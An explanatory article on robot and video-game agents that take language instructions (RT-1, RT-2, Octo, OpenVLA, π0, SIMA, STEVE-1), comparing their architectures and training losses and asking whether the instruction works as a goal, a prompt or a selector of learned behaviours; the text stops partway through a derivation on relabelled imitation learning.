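# Robot and game agents that follow language instructions: is the instruction a goal, a prompt or neither?

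## Giving a trained agent its goal in words

An instruction-conditioned policy is a trained neural network that controls a robot or a video-game character and takes an ordinary sentence as part of its input. The network receives images from a camera or screen and a command from a person, such as "pick up the apple", and outputs the next small arm movement or key press. RT-1, which Google researchers tested on kitchen robots in 2022, is an early large example. Octo, OpenVLA and π0 are similar but later robot systems, and SIMA is Google DeepMind's counterpart for video games. These systems are appealing because anyone who can write a short command can use one. Researchers disagree about what the sentence does in the network. Some treat it as a goal, others treat it as a prompt like those people type into a chatbot, and others suspect that it only selects among behaviours the network has already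 learned.

### How such an agent acts and learns

An *observation* is what the robot's sensors record at one moment, chiefly a camera image, often with readings of the joint positions. An *action* is one small command to the motors, such as moving the gripper slightly forward or closing it. The *policy* is the trained function that maps observations to actions, and it runs in a loop. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, describes the loop for RT-2, the successor to RT-1. The model receives the command with a camera image and returns a string of numbers, the arm moves a few inches, and the model receives the same command again with a new image. One errand may take dozens of rounds. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of the field, note that recent models for robot arms usually predict a short sequence of future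 actions, known as an action chunk, in each round. These models also receive the same command with each new image.

Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) formalize the problem in *RT-1*. At the first step, the policy receives an instruction and an image and produces a probability distribution over possible actions. The robot carries out one action drawn from that distribution, and the process repeats until a stopping condition is met. Each run, called an *episode*, ends with a reward of 1 if the robot performed the instruction and 0 if it did not. The *success rate* is the share of episodes with a reward of 1. RT-1 had a 97% success rate on more than 200 instructions from its training set, in trials that varied the objects' positions.

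*Imitation learning* trains a policy to predict the actions recorded in demonstrations. For RT-1, people steered 13 robots through about 130,000 demonstrations over 17 months, and each recording has a text label describing the instruction being carried out. *Reinforcement learning* has the policy act by trial and error and makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Lynch and Sermanet (2020) note in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* that imitation typically takes many human demonstrations, while reinforcement learning requires someone to design a reward for each task, which is hard to do well in a complex environment.

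Write ℓ for the sentence, oₜ for the observation at step t and aₜ for the action the human operator took at that step. The quantity that imitation learning minimises is then essentially the one in *CLIP-RT* (2024), a paper on training robots from language:

L = −E [ Σₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ, ℓ) ]

The sum runs over the steps of one demonstration, and E averages over all the demonstrations. The loss falls when the network gives a higher probability to what the operator did, whether or not the apple left the counter. This leaves a gap between what the designers want and what they train for. Brohan and colleagues define the aim of RT-1 as the highest average reward, which depends on outcomes, but they train it only on successful demonstrations, so every episode has the same reward and the loss never uses it. Some recent systems close part of the gap. Kadam and Parsa report that π\*0.6, a November 2025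 model from Physical Intelligence, also learns from its own attempts and from expert corrections, using an estimate of how much better than expected each action turned out.

### One formula, several names

The agent can be written as π(a | o, ℓ), the probability that the policy π assigns to action a given the observation o and the sentence ℓ. If o is fixed as the view of the counter with the apple and the drawer, most of the probability should fall on actions that move the gripper towards the apple when ℓ is "pick up the apple", and down to the handle when ℓ is "open the drawer". One network thus replaces many separate controllers, more than 700 if each of RT-1's training instructions is counted as needing its own.

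The formula does not settle what kind of thing ℓ is, because it would look the same for any extra input to a policy, whatever the input was called. Lynch and Sermanet describe three policies: π(a | s) for a single task, π(a | s, g) for a policy that also receives a task number or a picture of the desired end state, and π(a | s, l) for one that receives free-form language (s and l are their letters for the observation and the sentence). Their training method covers all the variants at once by giving each kind of task description its own encoder, which converts it into a list of numbers in a shared format. The policy receives only that list. The resulting policy accepted either a goal image or a sentence, and people had to write language labels for less than 1% of its training data. Lynch and Sermanet call the list a "latent goal", but the network would be the same if they had called it a latent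 prompt or a latent task label.

Usage across the field is correspondingly loose. The survey *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023) calls a policy with this formula "goal-conditioned". Another survey, *Bridging Language and Action* (2023), uses the same formula for policies that take language directly. It describes the change from systems that first turn language into a reward as one "from a goal specifier to a behavior specifier". In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) phrase the command as a question to a pretrained image-and-text model about which action the robot should take, and they speak of prompting the model. Kadam and Parsa's notation includes the sentence in the observation, with the camera images and joint readings, rather than giving it a separate slot.

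A policy can fit the formula π(a | o, ℓ) and still ignore the instruction ℓ. If its action probabilities for each observation o are the same for every ℓ, the robot at the counter will pick up the apple whatever anyone asks for. Its success rate could still be perfect in a test where the experimenter only asks for the apple.

Newer systems mix goals and prompts further. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, π0.7 receives, besides the task description, text for each subtask, tags for the quality and speed of a demonstration, and pictures of how the scene should look after an intermediate step. Such a picture is about as close to a goal as an input can get, while a quality tag is more like the phrases people add to a chatbot prompt to get a better answer.

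### Three views of the sentence

If the instruction is a goal, it describes an outcome for the policy to bring about, as in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, where training rewards one network for reaching whichever goal it is given. "Pick up the apple" then means that the apple should end up in the gripper, and the robot should adapt its movements to the scene as needed to achieve that.

On the prompt view, the instruction is input text for a pretrained model, and it shapes the agent's movements the way a prompt shapes a language model's output. Its effect depends on what the model learned about words and pictures before it was trained on robot data, so phrasing and added context may matter as well as the outcome it names.

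On the selection view, the instruction picks one of the behaviours in the training data, roughly as a button on a washing machine picks a programme. If the scene alone nearly determines the demonstrated behaviour, the agent can learn to choose actions from the scene and make little use of the words. *APT* (2026), a paper on instruction generalisation, calls this the "visual shortcut".

One well-known RT-2 trial fits all of these readings. As Lee recounts it, researchers stood a can of Coca-Cola on a counter near framed photographs of three celebrities and gave the command "move coke can to Taylor Swift". The robot moved the can to her picture, although she appeared nowhere in the robot data. The command can be read as naming an outcome, which the robot achieved, or as a prompt that drew on knowledge from the web. But RT-2 learned its movements from the RT-1 demonstrations, which cover 337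 instructions to move one object near another, so perhaps the words selected a familiar movement and web knowledge supplied only the destination. Brohan and colleagues write that the model's physical skills are limited to those in the robot data, but that its ability to interpret commands goes well beyond that data.

### What would tell the views apart

The views describe the same function, so they can differ only about how it behaves when the instruction changes in ways that training did not prepare the agent for.

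The instruction can be one the agent never saw in training. Brohan and colleagues held 21 instructions out of RT-1's training but made sure it had seen their parts. If "pick up the apple" was held out, for example, RT-1 had still trained on other instructions that mentioned the apple and had practised picking up other objects. Success on such a test is evidence against the network storing one fixed routine per sentence. The network could still be selecting routines in a subtler way, with the verb determining the movement and the noun determining the object.

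An instruction can also be reworded without changing its meaning. If "grab the fruit" and "pick up the apple" name the same outcome, we would expect the same behaviour from both on the goal view, while the prompt view leaves more room for the wording to matter. Lynch and Sermanet found that passing commands through a pretrained language model let their policy follow many synonyms it had no demonstrations for. They attribute this to the language model relating each new phrase to a command from the training set. That explanation is also compatible with the selection view, since the policy could merely be looking up the nearest known instruction.

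A cruder test is to blank out the sentence or replace it with an irrelevant one. If the robot still goes for the apple, it did not need the words to make that choice.

The most direct test of whether an agent follows its instruction is to ask for something new in a familiar scene, such as the drawer at a counter where a hundred demonstrations showed it picking up the apple. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Encoded but Not in Control* that ordinary success rates cannot show whether an agent is following the instruction or guessing the task, because in many datasets a given scene nearly always comes with the same task. They kept the scene fixed and asked for a different object that was visible and within reach. All four policies they tested, two of which also learn to predict future video, mostly went for the object from the scene's original task. The instruction still affected the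 policies, since all four did worse on the original task when the researchers replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence.

The answer may also vary within a single network. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a test in a simulated benchmark that swapped the instructions given to OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA. The policy followed the instruction when it was the only cue to the task, but ignored it when the layout of the objects predicted the task. Results like this make it risky to call a system's instruction a goal, a prompt or neither without saying what its training scenes had in common.

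### Why it matters which view is right

Someone who types a new instruction expects the machine to start working towards a different outcome. In Lynch and Sermanet's setting, the user can do this at any moment, either to set a new task or to make a small correction to the current movement. Suppose the robot is reaching for an apple and the user types "leave the apple, open the drawer". The user can redirect the robot this way if the instruction determines the outcome. But if the scene determines it, the instruction may change the details of the movement and the gripper will still close on the apple. A user who has only ever asked for what the robot was going to do anyway can't tell which kind of robot they have.

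The views also imply different kinds of mistake. If a policy worked towards outcomes and took the wrong one from the sentence, it would keep correcting its movements to reach that outcome, even if somebody moved the object away. If it had instead selected the wrong routine, it would be less persistent, but it could run that routine in a scene where the routine no longer made sense.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found two kinds of error, with different sources, across six models. In the first, the arm carries out the scene's old task despite a new instruction, so it may pick up the apple when the instruction names the drawer. In the second, the instruction determines which object the arm goes for, but the arm reaches for the place where that object stood during training. If someone has moved the apple to the far end of the counter, the gripper closes on nothing.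 More varied commands for the same scene might reduce the first error, but they would do little for the second if the apple always stood in the same spot.

### From template commands to pretrained models

The robot systems discussed here appeared over less than four years. RT-1 (December 2022) took commands that followed a simple template, a verb with one or more nouns. RT-2 (July 2023) started from a model already trained on images and text from the web, and its developers called this class of system vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Kadam and Parsa date Octo to May 2024, OpenVLA to June and π0 to October. They date Gemini Robotics to March 2025, π0.5 to April, Gemini Robotics 1.5 to October and π\*0.6 to November, followed by π0.7 in April 2026 and Qwen-VLA in May. Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July.

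## How six systems turn an instruction into actions

The six systems differ considerably in how they turn a sentence into movement, and several of the differences are relevant to whether the sentence acts as a goal, a prompt or a selector. All six contain a *transformer*, the type of network behind today's language models, which processes a sequence of units called *tokens*. In a language model a token is usually a word or part of one, but a token can also be a patch of an image or a motor command. An *embedding* is the list of numbers that represents a word, a sentence or an image inside a network. A network's *parameters* are the numbers that are adjusted during training, and engineers measure the network's size by counting them.

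### RT-1: the sentence adjusts the image features

RT-1 has 35 million parameters, far fewer than most of the models that followed it. Brohan and colleagues report that software chose the instruction before each demonstration in the training data, along with directions for rearranging the scene. The robot passed both to a human operator, who then performed the task with two virtual-reality controllers. The instruction therefore came before the behaviour, which is not true of every system below. The 744 instructions are less varied than their number suggests, since 713 of them ask the robot to pick an object up, move it near another, put it in a container or take it out of one.

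A pretrained text model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, converts the whole command into a single embedding. That embedding then changes how RT-1 processes its camera images. An image network computes *feature maps*, grids of numbers that record where in the picture some visual pattern appears. At several points inside this network a mechanism called FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation) rescales and shifts each feature map F according to the sentence ℓ:

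F′ = (1 + γ(ℓ)) · F + β(ℓ)

Here γ and β are learned functions of the sentence embedding. For "pick up the apple" they might amplify the features that respond to round red things and damp those that respond to drawer handles. Both functions output zero at the start of training so that the new layers don't disrupt the pretrained image network. The instruction therefore has no influence on RT-1's actions at first, and training increases that influence only as far as doing so lowers the loss.

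RT-1 then condenses each image into eight tokens, and the transformer receives the 48 tokens from the last six images. The sentence has already altered these image tokens, and the transformer receives no words directly. The image network with its FiLM layers has 16 million parameters and the transformer has 19 million. Together they account for the reported total of 35 million, so that total excludes the sentence encoder, which suggests that the encoder stayed fixed while the rest trained. If so, two commands with the same embedding will produce the same behaviour, however different their wording.

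An RT-1 action has eleven variables: seven for the arm and gripper, three for the wheeled base, and one that switches between moving the arm, moving the base and ending the episode. The designers divided the range of each variable into 256 equal bins, and the network predicts a bin for each. The network is trained with the imitation loss given earlier, which here is cross-entropy over the bins. It produces a new action three times a second.

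In one experiment the team added 209,000 grasps from a different robot. The recordings did not name the objects, so the team labelled them all "pick anything". This label distinguishes the two datasets but does not specify which object to choose.

### RT-2: the sentence becomes a question

RT-2 handles an instruction as it would a request to describe a photograph. The words of the command and the features of the camera image go into the model together. Brohan and colleagues made RT-2 by further training two existing image-and-text models, PaLI-X (in versions with 5 and 55 billion parameters) and PaLM-E (12 billion), to write robot actions as text.

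RT-2's robot data came from the RT-1 project, so it contains the same software-chosen instructions. Unlike RT-1, RT-2 trained at the same time on web material, mostly captions and questions about pictures. Robot data made up about half of the mixture for PaLI-X and two-thirds for PaLM-E. Both kinds of data train the same weights with the same loss, next-token prediction. Brohan and colleagues found that this mixture generalised better than robot data alone, and they attribute the gain to the model not forgetting what it had learned before. This design is much of what makes the prompt view plausible, because a command to RT-2 goes where a question to a chatbot would go.

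Suppose the command is "pick 7up can". Software inserts it into a fixed template, which gives the text "Q: what action should the robot take to pick 7up can? A:". The model receives this together with the current image and writes a string of integers. Brohan and colleagues print such a string for a robot that is about to pick up a 7up can:

1 143 129 123 145 114 115 127

(It comes from a variant of RT-2 that writes a short plan before the action, but the action format is the same.) Each integer from the second onwards is the number of a bin. To turn bin k back into a physical quantity, the control software needs to know the range that the 256 bins cover. A natural rule is to take the middle of the bin:

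value = low + (k + ½) · (high − low) / 256

The table below applies this rule with ranges invented for convenience: 5 cm either way for movement, 15 degrees either way for rotation, and 0 to 100% for the gripper.

| Integer | What it controls | Decoded value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | end the episode or carry on | carry on |
| 143 | movement along x | +6.1 mm |
| 129 | movement along y | +0.6 mm |
| 123 | movement along z | −1.8 mm |
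| 145 | rotation about x | +2.1° |
| 114 | rotation about y | −1.6° |
| 115 | rotation about z | −1.5° |
| 127 | gripper | about half of its range |

The leading 1 appears to mean "carry on", because every string in the paper begins with it, including those for tasks the robot has hardly started. The 55-billion-parameter version runs on remote servers because it is too large for the robot's own computer, and it completes the loop of image, answer and movement one to three times a second.

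The paper describes an action as eight integers and lists eight fields, but the example beside that description, "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", has only seven integers. If the string is decoded in the stated order, it has no value for the gripper. The later examples all have eight integers, so one is probably missing from the first.

The integers also have to exist as tokens. PaLI-X already has a separate token for each whole number up to 1,000. PaLM-E does not, so the researchers reassigned its 256 least-used tokens to the action bins. Whenever the question concerns a robot action, the software restricts the output to valid action tokens, and the model can't answer in prose. It writes the integers one at a time, each depending on those before it. Writing uⱼ for the j-th integer, the loss for one step of a demonstration is therefore

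−Σⱼ log p(uⱼ | u₁, …, uⱼ₋₁, o, ℓ)

This is the ordinary imitation loss with the action split into pieces.

### Octo: a sentence or a picture of the goal

In *Octo*, Ghosh, Walke and colleagues (2024) built a new transformer for robot control, in versions with 27 and 93 million parameters. They trained it on 800,000 episodes from 25 datasets in Open X-Embodiment, a collection that pools recordings from many laboratories. The instructions are the ones each laboratory supplied, and some of the datasets have none. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, contrasts this purpose-built network, which is not a VLA on a strict definition, with OpenVLA's adaptation of an existing image-and-text model.

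Octo accepts its task as either a sentence or a goal image. T5, a pretrained text model, turns a sentence into a series of tokens, whereas RT-1 receives a single summary of the whole command. A few image-processing layers turn a goal image into tokens. These task tokens come first in the sequence, followed by tokens for the last two camera observations. In the transformer, the observation tokens can draw on either kind of task token.

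Hindsight relabelling supplied the goal images. For each training example, the software picked a random later frame from the same recording and treated it as the goal. If a recording shows a gripper carrying an apple to a bowl, the goal could be the apple in the bowl or the apple in mid-air, and the recorded actions demonstrate how to reach either. The software also blanked out the sentence or the goal image at random, so that the network learned to work from either alone. For datasets without sentences, Octo always trained on goal images. Ghosh and colleagues point out that this lets the model learn control mostly from unlabelled recordings.

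Octo can take a goal image in place of a sentence, in the same input slot, but its training procedure doesn't quite support the conclusion that the sentence is also a goal. A relabelled image always shows a state that the recorded actions reached, whereas a sentence is just the label that came with the episode. The loss also doesn't require "put the apple in the bowl" and a photograph of the apple in the bowl to have similar effects inside the network, so it would take experiments to find out whether they share a meaning.

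Octo produces its movements by *diffusion*, the technique behind many image generators. The transformer runs once and condenses the task and observations into an embedding e. A small network, the *action head*, then starts from random numbers x in the shape of an action chunk and removes the noise over K steps:

xᵏ⁻¹ = α (xᵏ − γ · ε_θ(xᵏ, e, k) + fresh noise)

ε_θ is the head's estimate of the noise in xᵏ, while α and γ are constants that control the size of the steps (this γ has nothing to do with the one in FiLM). For training, the researchers add known noise to a recorded action, and the loss is essentially the squared error in the head's estimate of that noise. The sentence can influence the movement only through e.

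A diffusion head helps when demonstrators did the same task in different ways. If half of them went round a cup on the left and half on the right, a network trained with squared error to output a single guess will average the two routes, and the robot will hit the cup. A diffusion head can produce either route. Ghosh and colleagues found that the diffusion head outperformed both a squared-error head and one that used RT-1's bins.

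### OpenVLA: words and image patches in one sequence

OpenVLA, released a month later, uses RT-2's method again, but its weights and code are public. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment. As with Octo, the wording of the instructions depends on the laboratory that contributed the data. Two pretrained vision networks process the camera image, one chosen for recognizing what things are and the other for spatial detail. A small network converts their output into tokens that fit the input of Llama 2, an open language model from Meta. According to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), the image becomes 256 patches, which join the instruction's tokens in one sequence, and Llama 2 outputs tokens for a seven-number action.

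OpenVLA turns actions into tokens much as RT-2 does. RT-2's 256 bins cover the full range of each variable, so a single extreme movement in the data can widen them all, but OpenVLA's bins cover only the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles. If nearly all movements stay within 2 cm and one recording contains a jump of 10 cm, OpenVLA's bins are about five times narrower. Training again uses next-token prediction, with the loss computed only on the action tokens.

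OpenVLA starts from a language model but is fine-tuned only on robot data, whereas RT-2's mixture also includes captions and questions that help preserve the model's earlier abilities. Training made 27 passes through the data, compared with the usual one or two for language models, because performance on real robots kept improving until the network predicted more than 95% of the training action tokens correctly. This accuracy doesn't show that the network merely replays its demonstrations, but the training gave it ample opportunity to learn which movements go with which scenes.

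In an early experiment, the OpenVLA team fine-tuned two pretrained image-and-text models, LLaVA and IDEFICS-1, on the same robot dataset. The resulting policies did about equally well when the scene contained one object. When it contained several and the instruction specified which one to handle, the LLaVA policy's success rate was 35 percentage points higher, averaged over five tasks in one kitchen-sink setting. Since the robot data was the same, the difference must come from the models themselves. The test was small, but the result fits the idea that an instruction's effect depends on what the model learned before robot training.

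A later version, OpenVLA-OFT, replaces the action tokens with a small output network that produces continuous values directly. The variant OFT+ also brings back FiLM, which uses the average embedding of the instruction to modulate the features in both vision networks. The instruction therefore enters OFT+ twice, as tokens for Llama 2 and as an adjustment to the image features before Llama 2 receives them. The second route is essentially RT-1's, and the researchers added it even though they already had a 7-billion-parameter language model.

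### π0: a separate network for movement

π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, leaves the words and images to a pretrained model and gives the movement to another network. The pretrained part is PaliGemma, an image-and-text model of about 3 billion parameters, and the *action expert* adds roughly 300 million. The company's own training data comprised some 10,000 hours of demonstrations on seven robot configurations and 68 tasks, to which it added open datasets. The number of tasks is not comparable with RT-1's 744 instructions, because a single task such as clearing a table covers many objects and movements. The language labels combine the name of the whole task with descriptions of short segments, typically about two seconds long.

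The instruction and the camera images enter PaliGemma as tokens, and the action expert draws on the model's internal representation of both while it computes a movement. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), which describes an open robot system with a similar action head, says that the head decodes embeddings from the image-and-text model into "velocity vectors". These are velocities in a mathematical sense, and they come from a method called *flow matching*. Training works as follows:

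1. Take an action chunk A from a demonstration, and draw a chunk of random numbers ε with the same shape.
2. Pick a random τ between 0 and 1 and blend the two: x = (1 − τ)ε + τA. At τ = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated movement.
3. Give the network the blend, τ, the images, the joint positions and the instruction, and have it predict the direction and speed at which x should change to become the demonstrated movement. The correct answer is A − ε.
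4. Adjust the parameters to reduce the squared error.

With the camera images and joint positions together written as o, the loss is

L = E ‖ v_θ(x, τ, o, ℓ) − (A − ε) ‖²

To act, π0 draws new noise and moves it along the predicted velocity in ten small steps. Suppose a chunk held just one number, with a demonstrated value of 0.2 and starting noise of 0.8. The velocity should be −0.6 throughout, so each step subtracts 0.06 and the result is 0.2. A real chunk contains fifty actions, each with a value for every joint, and the velocity changes along the way. Octo's diffusion head also turns noise into movement, but it adds a little new noise at each step, whereas the path in flow matching is fixed once the starting noise is chosen.

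The instruction appears in this procedure only as an input to v_θ. Given the same noise and the same view of the counter, "pick up the apple" and "open the drawer" lead to different movements only if they change the velocities that v_θ predicts. The loss does not rule out the visual shortcut, in which the model predicts movements from the image and ignores the instruction.

### SIMA: from game annotations to Gemini

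SIMA tackles the same problem in video games, where it sees the screen and acts through the keyboard and mouse. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways Google DeepMind collected training data from human players. Some played freely, and annotators added instructions to the recordings afterwards. Others played in pairs, with one person telling the other what to do. The data covers more than ten environments, including a Viking survival game and a game in which the player is a goat. Training focused on instructions that take less than about ten seconds to carry out.

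What an agent can learn from a sentence depends on whether the sentence was written before or after the action. *SIMA 2* (2025), the report on the successor system, acknowledges that annotations written after free play "are not causally tied to the player's intent". A player may have walked to the campfire while looking for wood, but the annotation will read "go to the campfire". Octo's relabelling with images also assigns the goal afterwards, but it uses a later frame, which always shows where the episode went, whereas a person has to choose how to describe it. In the paired sessions, as in RT-1's data, the instruction always came before the action.

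SIMA 1 combines pretrained vision networks with a language encoder trained from scratch. According to *SIMA 2*, this limited the agent to the vocabulary of its annotated gameplay. If "hatchet" never occurs in the annotations, SIMA 1 has no earlier text training to draw on, whereas RT-1's sentence encoder would at least place the word near "axe". Transformers combine the encoded instruction with the screen image and a memory of earlier moments, and a policy network then outputs eight keyboard-and-mouse actions at a time.

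SIMA 1 is trained mainly by imitation, but it also learns to predict whether the goal has been completed. Compared with a loss on actions alone, this more directly encourages the network to represent whether the instruction has been fulfilled. It is not goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, because the agent learns to recognise when a player has reached the goal but gets no reward for reaching it itself.

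SIMA 1 also has a device for turning up the influence of the sentence when the agent runs. *Classifier-free guidance*, borrowed from image generation, computes the scores for each possible action twice, with the instruction and without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

guided score = score with instruction + λ · (score with instruction − score without)

If "turn left" scores 1.0 with the instruction and 0.4 without it, setting the guidance weight λ to 1 adds the 0.6 difference and raises the score to 1.6. Guidance only amplifies the influence the instruction already has, so it has no effect when the two scores are equal. Abi Raad and colleagues found that in their research environments the agent did noticeably worse without guidance, although it still followed language to a considerable extent.

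SIMA 2 replaces the core of this design with Gemini Flash-Lite, a general-purpose Google model. The model now receives the instruction in a text prompt, along with recent game frames and the agent's earlier output. Its reply can contain reasoning, remarks to the user and actions. Unlike RT-2, which gave tokens new meanings, SIMA 2 writes its actions as structured text, which a program converts into key presses and mouse movements.

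Most of SIMA 2's gameplay data still comes from people. Google DeepMind added a smaller set of recordings for which a larger Gemini model had written reasoning and dialogue to fit the action, and mixed in ordinary Gemini training data to preserve the model's other abilities. After this supervised stage, it trained SIMA 2 with reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result, so the agent's behavior no longer comes only from the imitation loss.

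### The designs side by side

The table gives SIMA 2 a row of its own, because it shares little with SIMA 1 beyond the games and the controls.

| System | Training data | Origin of the instructions | Where the sentence enters | Actions and main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (35 million parameters) | 130,000 episodes, 744 instructions | software, before each demonstration | one sentence embedding modulates image features | 11 binned values; cross-entropy |
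| RT-2 (5, 12 or 55 billion) | RT-1's robot data plus web images and text | as for RT-1 | as a question to a pretrained model | 8 integers; next-token prediction |
| Octo (27 or 93 million) | 800,000 episodes from 25 datasets | contributing laboratories; some data has none | task tokens, interchangeable with a goal image | action chunk by diffusion; squared error on noise |
| OpenVLA (7 billion) | 970,000 episodes | contributing laboratories | tokens beside image patches in Llama 2 | 7 action tokens; next-token prediction |
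| π0 (3.3 billion) | about 10,000 hours, 68 tasks, plus open datasets | task names and labels for short segments | tokens in PaliGemma, which the action expert draws on | chunk of 50 actions; flow matching |
| SIMA 1 | human play in over ten 3D environments | annotators after play, or a second player live | language encoder trained from scratch, combined with vision and memory | 8 keyboard-and-mouse actions; imitation plus goal-completion prediction |
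| SIMA 2 (Gemini Flash-Lite) | human play, synthetic reasoning and dialogue, Gemini's own data | as for SIMA 1, plus text from Gemini models | in a text prompt | structured text; supervised training, then reinforcement learning |

Most successors keep a pretrained model for words and images, and many follow π0 in adding a separate part for movement. *OpenEAI-Platform*, from June 2026, puts most of the pretrained models in recent robot systems at 2 to 4 billion parameters, well below the largest RT-2. Nvidia's GR00T N1, from March 2025, pairs an image-and-text model with an action module trained by flow matching. π0.5 writes a short description of the next subtask before it moves, and the later π\*0.6 and π0.7 introduced the changes to training and input mentioned earlier. The latest model in Google DeepMind's line is Gemini Robotics 2. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot*,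 from 13 October 2026, announces a service that lets companies upload demonstrations from their own robots, fine-tune the latest π model on them and run the result over the internet.

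## The view that an instruction is a goal

The best argument for treating these agents as large goal-conditioned policies is that their designers pose the problem that way. RT-1's stated aim is to maximize average reward across instructions. With "goal" in place of "instruction", this is the objective of goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. On this view, the designs in the previous section differ only in how the goal reaches the network. Several of the training methods also come from research in which the goal was a state of the world and which used no language.

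### Learning to reach many goals

In ordinary reinforcement learning one reward function covers every episode. In the goal-conditioned version the reward depends on a goal g, which the agent receives at the start. Write s for the state of the world, r_g(s, a) for the reward under goal g, and γ for a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, state the objective in essentially this form:

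maximise over π: E_g E_π [ Σₜ γᵗ r_g(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The outer average is over goals, and the inner one is over the episodes that the policy produces. The usual tool for this problem is a *Q-function*, Q(s, a, g), which gives the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy towards g. At the kitchen counter, Q is high for movements towards the apple when the goal is an apple in the gripper, and for movements towards the handle when the goal is an open drawer. An agent with accurate Q-values can improve by favouring actions that have high Q-values for its current goal.

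The idea goes back at least to Leslie Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993). In 2015 Tom Schaul and colleagues introduced the name "universal value function approximator" for a network that estimates values from both a state and a goal.

In practice, rewards can be too rare for a robot to learn from. A robot that moves at random, for example, will almost never put an apple in a drawer. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues addressed this in 2017 with *hindsight experience replay*. *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) describes the method as adding copies of each recorded step, with the original goal replaced by a state from later in the same episode. If the robot drops the apple on the floor, the original record has "apple in the drawer" as its goal and a reward of 0, while the copy has "apple on the floor" as its goal and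 a reward of 1. *ARCHER* (2018), a paper on a variant of the method, attributes the method's success to the balance it creates between successful and unsuccessful experience in the agent's memory.

Hindsight experience replay still passes these records to a reinforcement learning algorithm. In *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) replaced that algorithm with imitation learning. Any episode is a successful demonstration of how to reach the state in which it ended, so their agent acts, relabels its own episodes with the states they reached, learns to imitate them, and repeats the cycle, without an expert or a Q-function. They prove that this optimises a bound on the reinforcement learning objective, and they report better goal-reaching than the reinforcement learning algorithms of the time on several benchmarks.

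This result matters for robots because the agent's imitation loss, −log π(a | s, g), has the same form as RT-1's. If imitating relabelled episodes is a way of doing goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, then the lack of a reward in most robot training does not count against the goal view. The work is also connected to current systems through Dibya Ghosh, who later became a lead author of Octo.

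### From goal images to sentences

The goal in this recipe can be something other than a state. Eysenbach and colleagues use the broader term *outcome*, and they describe labelling as a probability p(e | s) that outcome e is achieved in state s. The outcome can be the state that the camera recorded, as with goal images, or a description that fits the state, such as "the apple is in the drawer". They count Lynch and Sermanet's work, in which a sentence can replace a goal image, as an example of the language version.

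A sentence specifies a goal less precisely than a photograph does. "The apple is in the drawer" is true wherever in the drawer the apple lies and whatever else is on the counter, whereas a photograph fixes the position of every visible object. On the goal view, the sentence leaves out details the user doesn't care about. The user also doesn't have to photograph a situation that doesn't exist yet.

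Octo accepts both goal images and sentences, so the two can be compared within one network. On tasks with the WidowX robot arm, Ghosh and colleagues found that Octo had a 25% higher success rate with goal images than with sentences. They suggest that the images give more information about how to achieve the task. They also note that only 56% of Octo's training data has language annotations, so the network had less practice with sentences. Either explanation is consistent with the goal view, but the experiment can't show that the two inputs have the same function inside the network. It was also small, with two language tasks per robot and ten trials per task. A later model, π0.7, uses goal images of intermediate steps alongside sentences.

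The clearest conversion of a sentence into a goal is in STEVE-1, an agent for the video game Minecraft. Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023), in *STEVE-1*, began with two existing models. VPT is a policy that had learned from 70,000 hours of Minecraft video, and MineCLIP gives text and short video clips embeddings that are similar when their content matches. Training the policy had three steps:

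1. Take a recording of play and choose later moments in it at random intervals.
2. For each stretch of play, set the goal to the MineCLIP embedding of the 16 frames at its end.
3. Fine-tune VPT to predict each recorded action from the frames so far and the current goal.

Lifshitz and colleagues call this "packed" hindsight relabelling because one long sequence contains several goals in turn. The policy therefore learns to switch goals partway through. The recordings totalled 54 million frames, 39 million from paid human players and the rest from VPT agents.

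None of these steps uses text. A separate small network, the *prior*, learns to turn the embedding of a sentence into one like that of a matching video. The team trained it on about 2,000 hand-labelled clips, plus automatically matched ones. When a user types "chop a tree", the prior produces a visual embedding, and the policy acts on that without receiving the words. The whole procedure cost about $60 in computing, and the agent reliably completed 12 of 13 early-game tasks.

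STEVE-1's input is a goal in the sense that it comes from a later point in the recording. But the embedding covers only 16 frames, which last less than a second, so it may represent an activity, such as swinging an axe at a trunk, as much as a result, such as having wood. A policy could satisfy it by reproducing what the clip shows.

SIMA's players annotate their free play afterwards, which is a human version of hindsight relabelling. In the paired sessions, which *SIMA 2* calls "setter-solver", the instruction comes first. A network trained on hindsight labels learns which actions tend to come before events that fit a sentence, whereas one trained on setter-solver data learns what a person does on hearing the sentence, including any failed attempts that survive the filtering. Learning how people respond to instructions is closer to what a user wants from an instructable agent, but it is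 plain imitation, so the theory of hindsight relabelling gives it less support.

### What relabelled imitation learns

Imitating relabelled episodes does not, in general, teach an agent the best way to reach its goal. To see why, let β(a | s) be the share of the recordings in which action a follows state s, whatever the goal was. Let p(g | s, a) be the chance of reaching g after taking a in s and then continuing as the recordings do. A network that minimises the imitation loss perfectly will reproduce the share of each action among the episodes that reached g. By Bayes' rule this share is

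p(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · p(g | s, a) / p(g | s)

The denominator is the same for every action, so

p(a | s, g) ∝ β(a | s) · p(g | s, a)

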